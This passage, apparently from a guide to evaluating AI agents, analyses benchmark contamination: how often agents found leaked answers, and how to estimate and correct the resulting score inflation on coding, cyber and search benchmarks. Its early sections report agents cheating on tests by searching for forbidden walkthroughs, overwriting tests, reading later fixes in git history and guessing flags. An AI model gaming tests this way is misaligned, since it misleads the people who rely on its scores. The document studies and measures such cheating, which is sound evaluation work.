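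CAISI's percentages also average over models that behaved differently. Both SWE-bench Verified cases came from o3, which made one attempt at each of 498 tasks, so its rate was 0.4%. Four other models had no such cases, which brought the average down to 0.1%.

Kouremetis and colleagues cite a higher figure from *Finding Widespread Cheating on Popular Agent Benchmarks* (2026), by Stein, Brown and colleagues. In 16 of the 464 successful Cybench runs they reviewed (3.4%), the agent had searched for published walkthroughs or overwritten tests. That study left out failed runs, which CAISI included in its total, and this raises the percentage even if the number of cases stays the same.

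According to The Decoder, AISI's rates for five models range from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. These rates include failed attempts and cover every kind of forbidden or out-of-scope action, so they are not rates of leaks. CAISI's data show that counting failed attempts can raise a rate considerably. Every model it checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so in most of their runs, but no guess succeeded, and the 0.3% includes none of these attempts.

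Kouremetis and colleagues report the highest figures. When the prompt did not forbid cheating, they flagged 167 of 506 runs (33.0%) and 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%). They counted any search for a walkthrough, even if it failed to find one, so some of the 78 passes may not have benefited from a leak. Other evaluators might not call these searches cheating, since the prompt did not forbid them.

| Study and test | What it counted | Out of | Rate |
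|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, SWE-bench Verified | Solved with later code found online | About 2,500 runs | 0.1% |
| CAISI, Cybench | Solved with a flag or walkthrough found online | All runs, about 1,300 | 0.3% |
| Stein, Brown and colleagues, Cybench | Solved through walkthrough searches or overwritten tests | 464 successful runs | 3.4% |
| AISI, its own cyber tests | Any attempt to cheat | All runs of each model | 7.8% to 14.1% |
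| Kouremetis and colleagues, 23 Cybench tasks | Any attempt to cheat | 506 runs | 33.0% |
| Kouremetis and colleagues, 23 Cybench tasks | Passes with any sign of cheating | 210 successful runs | 37.1% |

The same runs can produce very different rates, depending on what the evaluator counts. Suppose agents pass 200 of 1,000 runs. In 80 runs they try to find a forbidden answer, and in 10 of those they find one and pass because of it. The rate is 8% if the evaluator counts the runs with an attempt to find an answer as a share of all runs, 1% if it is successful uses as a share of all runs, and 5% if it is successful uses as a share of passes.

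The studies also tested different models with different tools and prompts. Kouremetis and colleagues lowered the share of runs with attempts by changing only the prompt. The share fell from 33.0% to 18.6% with a short instruction to solve the challenge legitimately, and to 8.5% with their strictest prompt. A published rate should therefore be reported with its count, its denominator and the agents' prompt. To compare two models, an evaluator should run both under the same conditions and review the runs with the same detector.

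## Estimating how much leaked answers raised a score

After estimating how many questions had leaks, the evaluator needs to know how much accuracy on those questions falls without them:

score inflation = share of questions with a leak × accuracy lost on them when the leak is removed.

Suppose an agent finds leaked answers to 60 of 1,000 questions and gets 54 of the 60 right, or 90%. Without the leaks, it would get 39 right, or 65%. Those questions make up 6% of the test, and the agent's accuracy on them would be 25 percentage points lower without the leaks, so the leaks raised its overall score by 0.06 × 25 = 1.5 points. A reported score of 70% would fall to 68.5%.

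For the earlier example of five copied answers in 100 tasks, the formula again gives 5 × (1 − *p*). The general version also covers leaked questions that the agent answered incorrectly, including any it got wrong because of the leak.

Multiplying a share of questions by a loss in accuracy estimates the inflation only if both figures describe the same questions. *Glasseek*, for example, reports the percentage of runs that tried to reach benchmark material. Multiplying that percentage by the accuracy lost on questions with retrieved answers would overstate the inflation.

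A detector's false alarms affect the estimate less than the leaks it misses. If it flags 40 harmless runs along with the 60 real leaks, the flagged share rises to 10%, but the 15 lost answers now come from 100 questions, so the average loss falls to 15 points and the product is still 1.5 points. If it finds only 40 typical leaks among the 60, the estimate falls to 1.0 point.

### Why clean questions are a poor comparison

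The evaluator can't see how the agent would have done in the same run without the leak. An easy substitute is the agent's accuracy on the questions that had no leak, but this works only if the leaked and unleaked questions are equally difficult.

Questions with leaked answers often differ in difficulty from the rest. Well-known questions have more copies online, and a model may already know their answers, which would make the leaked group easier. If agents search longer on hard questions and so find more copies of them, the leaked group would be harder.

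Suppose an agent scores 70% on 100 leaked questions and 60% on 900 clean ones. This 10-point difference is consistent with very different amounts of score inflation.

| Leaked questions compared with clean ones | Accuracy on leaked questions without the leak | Accuracy lost | Score inflation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 68% | 2 points | 0.2 points |
| Equally difficult | 60% | 10 points | 1.0 point |
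| Harder | 45% | 25 points | 2.5 points |

### Rerunning the leaked questions

A better method is to run the leaked questions again with the source of the leak blocked. Both runs then use the same questions, so differences in difficulty can't explain a change in accuracy.

Chance can still make scores differ between runs. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified without changing anything between runs. The gap between an agent's best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Scores varied even at temperature 0, which in theory makes a model give the same output every time. At that setting, one agent built on the model Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2%. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) lists other sources of variation outside the model, including tool errors and changes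 in external services.

Chance also biases the estimate if the evaluator reruns only the questions that the agent got right. In Bjarnason and colleagues' data, an agent using the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt but only 15.5% on all five attempts. So after solving a task once, it would solve it on all four other attempts less than half the time. Some first successes were lucky, and the agent will fail some of those questions on a rerun even if nothing is blocked. The evaluator should rerun every leaked question, including those the agent got wrong.

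The leaked questions also need a second rerun with the source still available. Suppose an agent found leaked answers to 100 of 1,000 questions and got 80 of them right in its original run. The evaluator then reruns those 100 questions twice, once with the source blocked and once with it available.

| | Right with the source blocked | Wrong with the source blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Right with the source available | 58 | 18 |
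| Wrong with the source available | 4 | 20 |

The agent gets 76 right with the source available and 62 with it blocked, a loss of 14 points. Comparing the blocked run with the original run would give 18. The inflation is 0.10 × 14 = 1.4 points.

Only the 22 questions whose results differed between the two reruns affect the difference. Its standard error is √(18 + 4 − 14²/100) / 100, or about 4.5 points, so the 95% interval for the loss runs from about 5 to 23 points. The inflation could therefore be from 0.5 to 2.3 points. Repeating both reruns several times would narrow that range by averaging out some of the chance variation, but a small set of questions would still limit how far it narrows.

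The agent may not find the leak again on every question in the unblocked rerun. If it finds the leak on only 70 of the 100 questions, the 14-point difference understates the effect of a leak. Dividing by 0.7 gives 20 points per leaked question and an inflation of 2.0 points for the original run. This correction assumes the block has no effect on the other 30 questions.

That assumption can fail, because blocking a site may also remove pages with legitimate help, which would make the estimate too high. Luo and Peng (2026) warn in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* that a block can also change the rest of the agent's search. The evaluator can limit this effect by withholding only the pages that gave the answer away. If the agent finds another copy of the answer elsewhere, the estimate will be too low, so someone should also check the blocked runs for leaks.

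Some developers block known sources of leaked answers from the start. *MiroThinker* (2025), which describes a family of research agents, disabled access to Hugging Face in its tools and averaged repeated runs on benchmarks with highly variable results. Blocking reduces the effect of leaked answers on the score, but measuring how much they would have raised it also requires unblocked runs.

### Three search agents on three benchmarks

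Han and colleagues used both comparisons in the first formal study of search-time contamination. In May and June 2025, they tested Perplexity's Sonar Pro, Sonar Reasoning Pro and Sonar Deep Research on Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They counted a leak when an agent retrieved a Hugging Face address containing the benchmark's name.

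| Agent | Humanity's Last Exam | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 84 of 2,500 (3.4%) | 52 of 4,326 (1.2%) | 42 of 1,792 (2.3%) |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 86 of 2,497 (3.4%) | 48 of 4,326 (1.1%) | 34 of 1,792 (1.9%) |
| Sonar Deep Research | 80 of 2,379 (3.4%) | 43 of 4,326 (1.0%) | 74 of 1,781 (4.2%) |

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonar Pro was over 10 points more accurate on leaked questions than on clean ones, and Sonar Deep Research was 20 points more accurate. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro answered every leaked question correctly, about 7 points better than on the clean ones. These differences could arise because the answers leaked, because the leaked questions were easier, or both.

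Han and colleagues therefore reran the leaked questions with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by the roughly 15% mentioned earlier. They don't specify whether the fall is relative or in percentage points, but percentage points is more likely because their chart plots the difference between the two accuracies.

For Sonar Pro on Humanity's Last Exam, the calculation is then

84 / 2,500 × 15 points = 0.5 points,

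or about 13 questions. If the 15% were instead a relative fall from an accuracy of, say, 40%, the agent would lose 6 points on the leaked questions and only 0.2 points overall.

The 15-point figure is approximate and summarizes several agents and benchmarks. If 19 of Sonar Pro's 84 answers changed from right to wrong and 6 from wrong to right, a net loss of 13, the 95% interval for the inflation would run from about 0.1 to 0.9 points. Even 0.9 points is small compared with the 2.2-point lead of OpenAI's o3 over o4-mini, which Han and colleagues cite as an example of a close ranking on this benchmark.

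They report no unblocked rerun, so some of the fall could be due to chance. But they chose which questions to rerun by the addresses the agent retrieved rather than by whether it passed, which avoids the bias from rerunning only successes. Their estimate covers only leaks from Hugging Face, and it may not apply to other agents, because the Claude, Gemini and OpenAI agents they tried almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link.

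Blocking Hugging Face lowered Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on the leaked GPQA questions, which suggests that the leaks had raised its score. Comparing leaked questions with clean ones would not have revealed this, because the agents were no more accurate on the leaked questions, and sometimes less accurate.

If the leaked questions were harder, that would explain both results. For example, an agent might score 70% on clean questions and 69% on leaked ones, then fall to 59% on the leaked ones after the block. The leak would have added 10 points on those questions, nearly offsetting their greater difficulty.

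The GPQA sample also has fewer distinct questions than attempts. Each agent attempted every question four times, so the 74 leaked attempts by Sonar Deep Research could come from as few as 19 questions.

### Five search conditions

Han and colleagues also ran the full benchmarks under five search conditions.

| Condition | What the agent could search | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The open web | The starting point |
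| No search | Nothing | Everything search adds, from leaks and legitimate research |
| Hugging Face blocked | All other sites | The contribution of Hugging Face that other sites can't replace |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Compared with no search, what Hugging Face adds by itself |
| Date cutoff | Pages from before the benchmark's release | The contribution of later pages, whether leaks or legitimate sources |

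With search, Sonar Deep Research's score roughly tripled on Humanity's Last Exam and more than doubled on SimpleQA. Blocking Hugging Face lowered scores on both benchmarks by far less than search had raised them, so most of the benefit came from other sites. The comparison doesn't show how much of that benefit was legitimate.

With the date cutoff, scores on these benchmarks were lower than in the default condition but still well above those without search. The cutoff could have lowered scores by removing pages that copied or discussed the questions after their release, or by removing other useful newer pages. GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, which suggests that the models could answer most of its questions from what they already knew.

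Comparing two runs of the full benchmark can reveal large effects, but an inflation of 0.5 points would be hard to detect. If one answer in five changed by chance between the runs, the difference between their scores on 2,500 questions would have a margin of error of about 1.8 points. Rerunning only the 84 leaked questions would cost much less and, under the assumptions used for Sonar Pro, would reduce that margin to about 0.4 points on the total score.

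### Leaked answers to medical questions

Wang and colleagues' main agent, Tongyi Deep Research, retrieved the answer to 507 of 2,089 MedMCQA questions, about a quarter. It got 481 of those 507 right, or 95%.

The researchers had no blocked rerun to show how many of the 507 it would have answered correctly anyway. They compared groups of questions instead, on the stated assumption that the groups were similarly difficult. The estimate for MedMCQA depends heavily on the choice of comparison group:

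- On questions without any metadata leakage, the agent was 90.2% accurate. If that is also how it would have done on the 507 leaked questions, the inflation is 0.243 × 4.6 = 1.1 points.
- On questions with metadata leakage only, it was 84.4% accurate. This gives 2.5 points.
- With web search off, it was 72.5% accurate on the whole benchmark. This gives 5.4 points, but includes the loss of legitimate research.

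### The claim of up to 4%

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that search-time contamination can inflate performance "by up to 4%". Elsewhere they attribute this figure to a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They don't show how they calculated it, but it matches one comparison in their results. The agent scored 24.83% on all 149 questions and 20.78% on the 77 without metadata leakage, a difference of 4.05 points.

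This comparison defines contamination very broadly. It treats all 72 questions with metadata leakage as affected, even if the only sign of leakage was a suspicious address in the search results. The agent retrieved the answer to only 3 of these questions, and it got all 3 right. If it had failed all 3 without the leaks, its score would have fallen from 37 to 34 correct answers, or by 2.0 points. At least half of the 4-point difference must therefore have another cause.

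The same calculation for all six benchmarks also gives implausible results. The last column of the table shows the most that the detected answers could have added to the score, which is the number of questions with detected answers that the agent got right, divided by the total number of questions in the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Answers retrieved | Accuracy on all questions | Accuracy without metadata leakage | Difference in points | Most that retrieved answers could add, in points |
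|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 34 of 1,273 | 91.28% | 92.78% | −1.50 | 2.6 |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 42 of 544 | 94.86% | 94.24% | +0.62 | 7.5 |
| MedMCQA | 507 of 2,089 | 87.34% | 90.24% | −2.90 | 23.0 |
| MedXpertQA | 23 of 2,450 | 40.61% | 37.64% | +2.97 | 0.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam subset | 3 of 149 | 24.83% | 20.78% | +4.05 | 2.0 |
| Medbullets | 9 of 298 | 76.17% | 74.38% | +1.79 | 2.7 |

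On MedMCQA, which had by far the most leaked answers, the subtraction suggests that leaks lowered the score by 2.9 points. On MedXpertQA, it gives an effect four times as large as the detected answers could have had. The most likely explanation is that questions with metadata leakage differed in difficulty from those without it.

Missed leaks could account for some of the 4 points. To explain all 4, the agent would have needed about six extra correct answers from leaks, at least three of them on questions where the detector found no answer. The difference could also be due to chance. The agent correctly answered 16 of the 77 questions without metadata leakage and 21 of the 72 with it, and the resulting 4.05-point estimate has a 95% interval of about −3 to 11 points.

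The evidence therefore doesn't establish that leaked answers raised the score by 4 points on this subset. On other benchmarks, the increase could be more than 4 points. This could be true of MedMCQA, for example, if the agent would have done poorly on the leaked questions without help.

### How answers changed after a leak

Wang and colleagues also tracked the agent's tentative answer at each turn, a step in which the agent reasons and then searches, opens a page or answers. On MedMCQA, the tentative answer was correct in 19% of the turns in which the agent retrieved a leaked answer and in 79% of the turns immediately afterwards. On MedQA, the share rose from 8% to 90%.

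Such abrupt changes are good evidence that the agent used the leaked answers, but they greatly overstate how much the leak raised the score. The researchers counted a turn as wrong if the agent had not yet answered. Without web search, the same agent eventually answered 72.5% of MedMCQA questions correctly, so the 19% probably reflects many unfinished attempts. The agent might have solved some of those questions a few turns later without the leak.

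Another analysis takes timing into account with a Cox model, which medical researchers use to study how long patients survive. Here the event is the agent's first correct answer. For each turn *t*, the model estimates the chance of that event if it has not happened yet:

*h*(*t*) = *h*₀(*t*) × exp(*β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + *β*₃*x*₃).

*h*₀(*t*) is the chance of a first correct answer at turn *t* if nothing has leaked so far. Each *x* is 1 if one type of leakage (metadata, question context or answer) has occurred by that turn and 0 if it hasn't. Each type has its own *β*, and the hazard ratio, exp(*β*), is the factor by which that type of leak multiplies the chance of a first correct answer.

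On MedMCQA, the hazard ratio for retrieving the answer was 2.27. If an agent had a 10% chance of reaching the correct answer on the next turn, a leak would raise it to about 23%. Over three such turns, the leak would raise its chance from 27% to 54%.

The ratio for answer leakage was above 2 on every benchmark. It was highest on the Humanity's Last Exam subset, at 8.92, but the 95% interval ran from 2.5 to 32 because there were so few leaks. The ratio for metadata leakage was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks.

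A hazard ratio doesn't measure how much leaks raised the score. If a leak lets an agent reach the correct answer on turn 5 instead of turn 12, the ratio rises but the final score stays the same. The model also doesn't adjust for question difficulty, so part of the association may come from the kinds of questions on which the agent found leaks.

### Coding tasks with and without the fix

For some coding benchmarks, evaluators can remove a leak without changing the rest of the task. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) ran SWE-Bench Pro in its public containers, which contained later fixes in the git history, and in cleaned copies with the same working files. Claude Opus 4.6's score fell from 57.45% in the public containers to 50.58% in the cleaned copies. This 6.87-point drop covers the whole benchmark, so it directly estimates how much the leak raised the overall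 score.

The effect would have looked smaller from the logs alone. Opus 4.6 displayed the official fix with `git show` on 4.67% of tasks, which could have added at most 4.67 points to its score. The remaining 2.2 points may have come from fixes it saw through other commands, such as `git log -p`, which lists past changes in full, or from chance. The gaps Bjarnason and colleagues found between best and worst runs were all at least that large.

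GPT-5.4 lost only 3.32 points, although it used `git show` on 5.33% of tasks. It may have been able to solve some of those tasks unaided.

The prompt can greatly increase how much leaked answers raise a score. When the researchers told two Qwen models to inspect the git history, the models scored about 17 and 21 points higher in the public containers than in the cleaned ones. An estimate made with one prompt may therefore be far too low for another.

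*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) made a similar comparison on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Multilingual. It tested eight models with the same harness before and after removing later commits. None scored higher afterwards. Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8.0 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5.0 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2.0.

The consistent drop across models is better evidence of inflation than any single small drop. If chance changed the result on 15% of tasks between runs, the margin of error for one model would be about 4.4 points. Qwen's 2-point drop would be well within that margin, but Opus's 8-point drop would exceed it. Repeated runs with and without the later commits would show how much of each difference between models is real.

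### Unequal gains between models

A leak can affect how models rank if it helps some more than others. Luo and Peng tested this on 135 questions from HotpotQA, a benchmark that requires models to combine facts from Wikipedia. In one condition, a model had only the intended sources. In another, one of those sources also stated the correct answer.

Each model answered every question four times per condition. The information arrived as search results, tool records, memory entries or messages from another agent. Because attempts at the same question aren't independent, the researchers calculated their intervals by repeatedly resampling questions, keeping all attempts at each question together.

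| Model | Without the added answer | With the added answer | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 67.0% | 83.9% | 16.9 points |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | 72.0% | 83.3% | 11.3 points |

The larger model led by 5.0 points (95% interval 0.2 to 10.2) without the added answer and trailed by 0.6 points (interval 5.2 behind to 4.1 ahead) with it. The leak hid the larger model's advantage, but the data don't show that it reversed the models' order.

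The larger model had less to gain because it could already answer more of the questions. These are small, older models, and the researchers made the answers easy to find, so the gains aren't estimates of how much ordinary leaks raise scores. But they show why evaluators should estimate inflation separately for each model, even when all the models have access to the same leak.

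## Separating recall, retrieval and reasoning

Excluding leaked answers from a score doesn't show how the agent got the others right. Suppose the agent correctly names the botanist linked to the Madeira moss and the greenhouse lawsuit in three separate runs. In the first, the model knew the name from training. In the second, the agent found a biography that mentions every clue. In the third, it found only a school register and a court notice that misspelled the name, and worked out that both referred to the same man. All three runs get full marks, but the first is poor evidence that the agent could identify someone the model had never read about.

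Evaluators separate these explanations by changing one condition and keeping the others fixed.

| Comparison | What changes | What a large difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| No search against search | Access to outside information | The agent needed to look things up |
| One search engine against another | How well the engine finds documents | The score depends on the engine as well as the model |
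| Search against supplied documents | Whether the agent has to find the evidence | Most failures came from finding evidence, not from reasoning about it |
| Old facts against facts newer than the model | What the model could have learned in training | The model relied on memory, or the new questions are harder |

### What a closed-book score includes

*LiveBrowseComp* tested six models without tools on four benchmarks, allowing four attempts per question and counting a question as solved if any attempt was correct. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

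This way of counting can overstate how often a model answers correctly. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, but its average per attempt could be anywhere from 11% to 44.5%. The prompt also told models to make an educated guess when unsure, so they may have inferred some correct answers from the clues rather than recalled them.

The researchers turned off DeepSeek-V4-Pro's extended reasoning in its closed-book runs but left it on for the GLM and Kimi models. That may have lowered DeepSeek's closed-book score and so inflated its 49-point gain from search.

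*RECON* (2026), a test of how well agents combine facts from long case files, used closed-book runs to find questions that models could answer from memory. The researchers told three models to abstain unless they were confident, and removed a question only if at least two answered it correctly. This removed 190 of 1,604 questions (11.8%). A newer model may still know some of the answers that those three did not.

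A closed-book run can understate what a model remembers. A model that can't produce a botanist's name unprompted may recognize it in a list of search results.

### A fixed collection of documents

BrowseComp sends agents to the live web, where pages and rankings change between runs. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, August 2025) replaces the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents, so evaluators can change the model or the search engine while the evidence stays the same.

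To build the collection, the researchers gave o3 each BrowseComp question with its answer and asked it to find web pages supporting every clue. Fourteen university students then spent more than 400 hours checking the pages. They marked the passages that supported each clue, checked whether a person could answer the whole question from the evidence, and searched for more if not. The questions have an average of 6.1 evidence documents each, of which 2.9 contain the answer.

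The collection also needed misleading near-matches, or almost any search would find the right page. GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries, and the researchers added the pages that Google returned for them. For the botanist, this method might add pages about other moss collectors and other people's greenhouse lawsuits. Each question has an average of 76 such documents.

### Changing only the search engine

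Chen and colleagues tested each model with two search engines. BM25, a standard method, ranks documents by the words they share with the query. Qwen3-Embedding-8B uses a language model to match queries with documents of similar meaning, even if the wording differs. These are the accuracies from 2025:

| Model | BM25 | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.90% | 70.12% | 14.2 |
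| o3 | 49.28% | 63.49% | 14.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 28.67% | 42.89% | 14.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.04% | 28.67% | 9.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.54% | 33.01% | 17.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.54% | 36.14% | 20.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 20.8 |

An evaluator who gave each model a different search engine could easily rank the models wrongly. gpt-oss-120B beat GPT-4.1 by 14.1 points when both used BM25 and by 7.5 points when both used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the better engine. If gpt-oss-120B had used BM25 and GPT-4.1 had used Qwen3-Embedding-8B, GPT-4.1 would have appeared to lead by 6.8 points.

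Using one engine for every model doesn't fully solve this problem, because the models' ranking can depend on the engine. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored higher than Flash with BM25 and lower with the other engine, though both gaps are small and chance could explain much of them.

With the better engine, o3 retrieved 73% of the evidence documents over a whole run, up from 57%, and its average number of searches fell slightly, from 25.9 to 24.0.

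Accuracy also depends on how much of each document the agent can read. The search tool showed only about the first 512 tokens (words or parts of words) of each document. When the researchers added a tool for reading whole documents, GPT-4.1's accuracy with the better search engine rose from 35.42% to 43.61%.

A newer paper, *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), supports this. It replaced the search engine with ordinary command-line tools, which Claude Sonnet 4.6 used to search the raw files. The model's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus rose from 69.0% with Qwen3-Embedding-8B to 80.0%. Most of the gain came from making better use of the documents it found, for example by searching within them for an exact phrase, rather than from finding more of the documents that contain answers. Command-line search also helped the much smaller GPT-5.4 nano in a minimal harness, so the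 benefit isn't limited to one model.

The number of searches is a poor substitute for these comparisons. In the 2025 tests, GPT-5 and o3 averaged more than 20 searches per question, while the much weaker Qwen3-32B averaged about one. But *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compared six agents and found that the amount of searching did not predict accuracy, and that stronger agents repeated themselves less.

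### Supplying the documents

To test how well models reason from good evidence, Chen and colleagues gave them all the evidence documents for each question at the start. GPT-4.1 answered 93.49% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3-32B answered 83.25%, up from 10.36% with the better search engine. People checked the questions GPT-4.1 got wrong and confirmed that the documents contained enough information to answer them.

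Most of the failures with search therefore came from work that the supplied documents made unnecessary. Besides finding pages, an agent that searches has to tell evidence from near-matches, notice which clue is still unsupported and decide when to stop. The 58-point gap between GPT-4.1's scores with search and with supplied documents reflects all of these tasks. The 93.49% score with supplied documents does not measure reasoning alone, since the model could still use its memory.

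*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated these comparisons with newer models and a much larger collection. It adapted questions from four benchmarks to ClimbMix, a set of 553 million documents that other researchers had assembled for training language models. The table gives accuracy for the strongest and the smallest of the three models tested.

| Questions | GPT-6.1 Sol, closed book | GPT-6.1 Sol, search | Qwen 3.5 9B, closed book | Qwen 3.5 9B, search |
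|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (80) | 52.5% | 85.0% | 5.0% | 16.3% |
| Total Recall QA (68) | 86.8% | 94.1% | 39.7% | 57.4% |
| DeepSearchQA (71) | 70.4% | 90.1% | 12.7% | 39.4% |
| HotpotQA (204) | 89.7% | 94.6% | 27.5% | 70.1% |

The same benchmark can test different abilities in different models. On HotpotQA, search added 42.6 points for Qwen but only 4.9 for GPT-6.1 Sol. GPT-6.1 Sol already knew or could infer most of the answers, so HotpotQA is now largely a closed-book test for that model, even when search is available.

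With search, GPT-6.1 Sol failed 34 of the 423 questions. When the researchers supplied the supporting documents, it answered 32 of those 34 correctly. Some of that improvement could be chance, because the researchers ran each condition once and rerunning only failures favors a higher score. The samples are also small, so the 95% interval for the 32.5-point gain on the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions extends at least 10 points in either direction.

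### Questions that dropped out

BrowseComp has 1,266 questions, and BrowseComp-Plus keeps 830.

| Stage | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
| Original BrowseComp | – | 1,266 |
| o3 gave no supporting evidence | 124 | 1,142 |
| The software couldn't download a cited page | 137 | 1,005 |
| The question failed human review | 175 | 830 |

In the first stage, o3 sometimes made formatting errors and sometimes declined because its confidence was low. These low-confidence refusals could bias the benchmark, because questions whose evidence o3 can't find even when it has the answer are probably harder than average. Removing them would raise scores in general. It could also favor o3 over models that search differently, since the remaining questions are ones whose evidence o3 could usually find.

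The selection could have a large effect on the score. Of the 830 questions, o3 answered 527 (63.49%) correctly. Its score on the full set would have been 41.6% if it had failed all 436 missing questions and 76.1% if it had answered them all correctly. Neither extreme is likely. The students partly corrected the selection by adding evidence that o3 had missed, but only for questions that had survived the first two stages. A BrowseComp-Plus score is therefore safer for comparing search engines on the same questions than for estimating performance on BrowseComp.

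CMASS is even more selective. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept 80 of the 830 questions and left only 37 of those unchanged. They kept a question only if ClimbMix contained evidence for every fact in it. Since ClimbMix is training material, this may favor facts that models have learned, which could help explain GPT-6.1 Sol's high closed-book score.

### Questions about the last 90 days

Evaluators can also reduce the role of memory by asking about events after the model's training. Each of the 335 questions in *LiveBrowseComp* depends on at least one fact published in the 90 days before its developers built the benchmark, in the first half of 2026.

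The developers drew these facts from databases of news, films, video games, software flaws, sports and earthquakes. They discarded famous events because models may learn about them quickly through later updates. In one question, the agent has to name an eight-minute film released in March 2026 from clues about its two production companies.

People wrote the questions, and others checked them. The checkers dropped a question if any of three people solved it within 30 minutes, or if older pages could replace all of the recent evidence. The filtering seems to have worked, because every model scored below 2% closed-book.

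To compare difficulty, the developers asked another group of people to solve questions from both BrowseComp and the new benchmark, and to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones.

The models scored much lower on the new questions than on BrowseComp. GPT-5.4 fell from 72.1% to 43.2%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 69.3% to 41.4%. The abstract gives the drop as 25 to 40 points, but the published scores of the 11 models put it at 13.8 to 35.8 points, with an average of 28.6.

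### Memory or harder searching

The developers attribute the drop to the loss of remembered answers, since people found the two sets equally hard. That comparison makes a large difference in general difficulty unlikely, but one set could still be harder for agents for reasons other than memory. All the agents used the same search service, and if it was slow to index new pages about obscure subjects, people using another search engine would have had an advantage.

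If a model lost only the answers it had fully memorized, its score should drop by no more than its closed-book score on old questions. The table includes the six models with published closed-book scores on BrowseComp-Plus.

| Model | Closed book, right at least once in four attempts | BrowseComp, with search | LiveBrowseComp, with search | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
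| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |

For five of the six models, the drop is larger than the closed-book score, even though one correct answer in four attempts is enough for a question to count toward that score. MiniMax M2.5 answered more than twice as many questions correctly closed-book as Kimi-K2.5, but its drop was only 2.3 points larger. Recall of complete answers therefore doesn't seem to explain the whole drop.

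Partial memory could explain some of the rest. A model may not have memorized the botanist's name but may remember which schools had botanical gardens in the 1890s, and so choose a better query. Searching harder could also explain some of it, and the data aren't enough to separate the two.

An evaluator could also separately score the old questions that a model never answers correctly closed-book. Suppose that, with search, the model scores 60% on all the old questions and 30% on the new ones. If it also scores 30% on the old questions it couldn't answer from memory, remembering complete answers could account for the whole drop. If it scores 50% on them, remembering complete answers would account for about a third of the drop. This check is imperfect because answers the model doesn't know may also be harder to find.

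There is weaker evidence that the new questions change how the models rank. The developers report a rank correlation of 0.87 between BrowseComp and its Chinese version, compared with 0.74 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark. Much of the disagreement comes from DeepSeek v3.2, which ranked last of 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on the new questions. Without it, the published scores give a rank correlation of 0.92 between BrowseComp and the new benchmark.

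Models trained on data from after early 2026 may have seen the facts in *LiveBrowseComp*. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) uses three AI agents to write and check questions from recent web pages, so its developers can easily replace old questions. It has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. But unless people also solve both the old and new sets, it is hard to tell whether a later drop in model scores reflects fresher facts or harder questions.

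### When search makes no difference

Offering search hardly changed the average score on OWE-Bench's engineering tasks. Cole and colleagues compared 2,080 runs by five models, with the same time limits and the same instructions apart from a short section on web access. No single task showed a clear difference after the researchers corrected for testing 26 tasks at once.

The effect of using search could be larger than the overall difference of 0.003. If offering search affected only the 13% of runs that used it, that difference implies an effect of 0.003 / 0.13 = 0.023 per run that searched, with a 95% interval from about −0.08 to 0.14. This interval includes a benefit of 0.1, which would be substantial on a scale from 0 to 1. The follow-up in which nearly every agent searched is more informative, but it was small, and its comparison runs took place two days later.

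The researchers also read 363 runs that had used the web, including some from other experiments. Retrieved content changed the final product in 110 of them. Reviewers judged that it helped in 72 and hurt in none, though in three other runs the agent spent at least two hours on ideas from the web that it later abandoned. In one run, Opus 5.5 had already planned its approach to a graphics-chip task when it looked up the exact syntax of an instruction. Nine minutes later, it had a faster working program.

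The agents often named the relevant method before searching, so they remembered methods that a less knowledgeable engineer would have had to look up. The offline runs therefore measure memory and reasoning together, and the lack of a gain from search doesn't mean that the agents succeeded by reasoning alone.

### A two-by-two example

FABench's four settings and the five search conditions of Han and colleagues change what an agent can search but not what the model knows. An evaluator can vary both by using old and new facts, each with search on and off. Suppose the two sets of questions are equally hard to research, and an agent gets these invented results:

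| | Search off | Search on | Gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| New facts | 2% | 45% | 43 points |
| Old facts | 40% | 75% | 35 points |
| Gain from old facts | 38 points | 30 points | |

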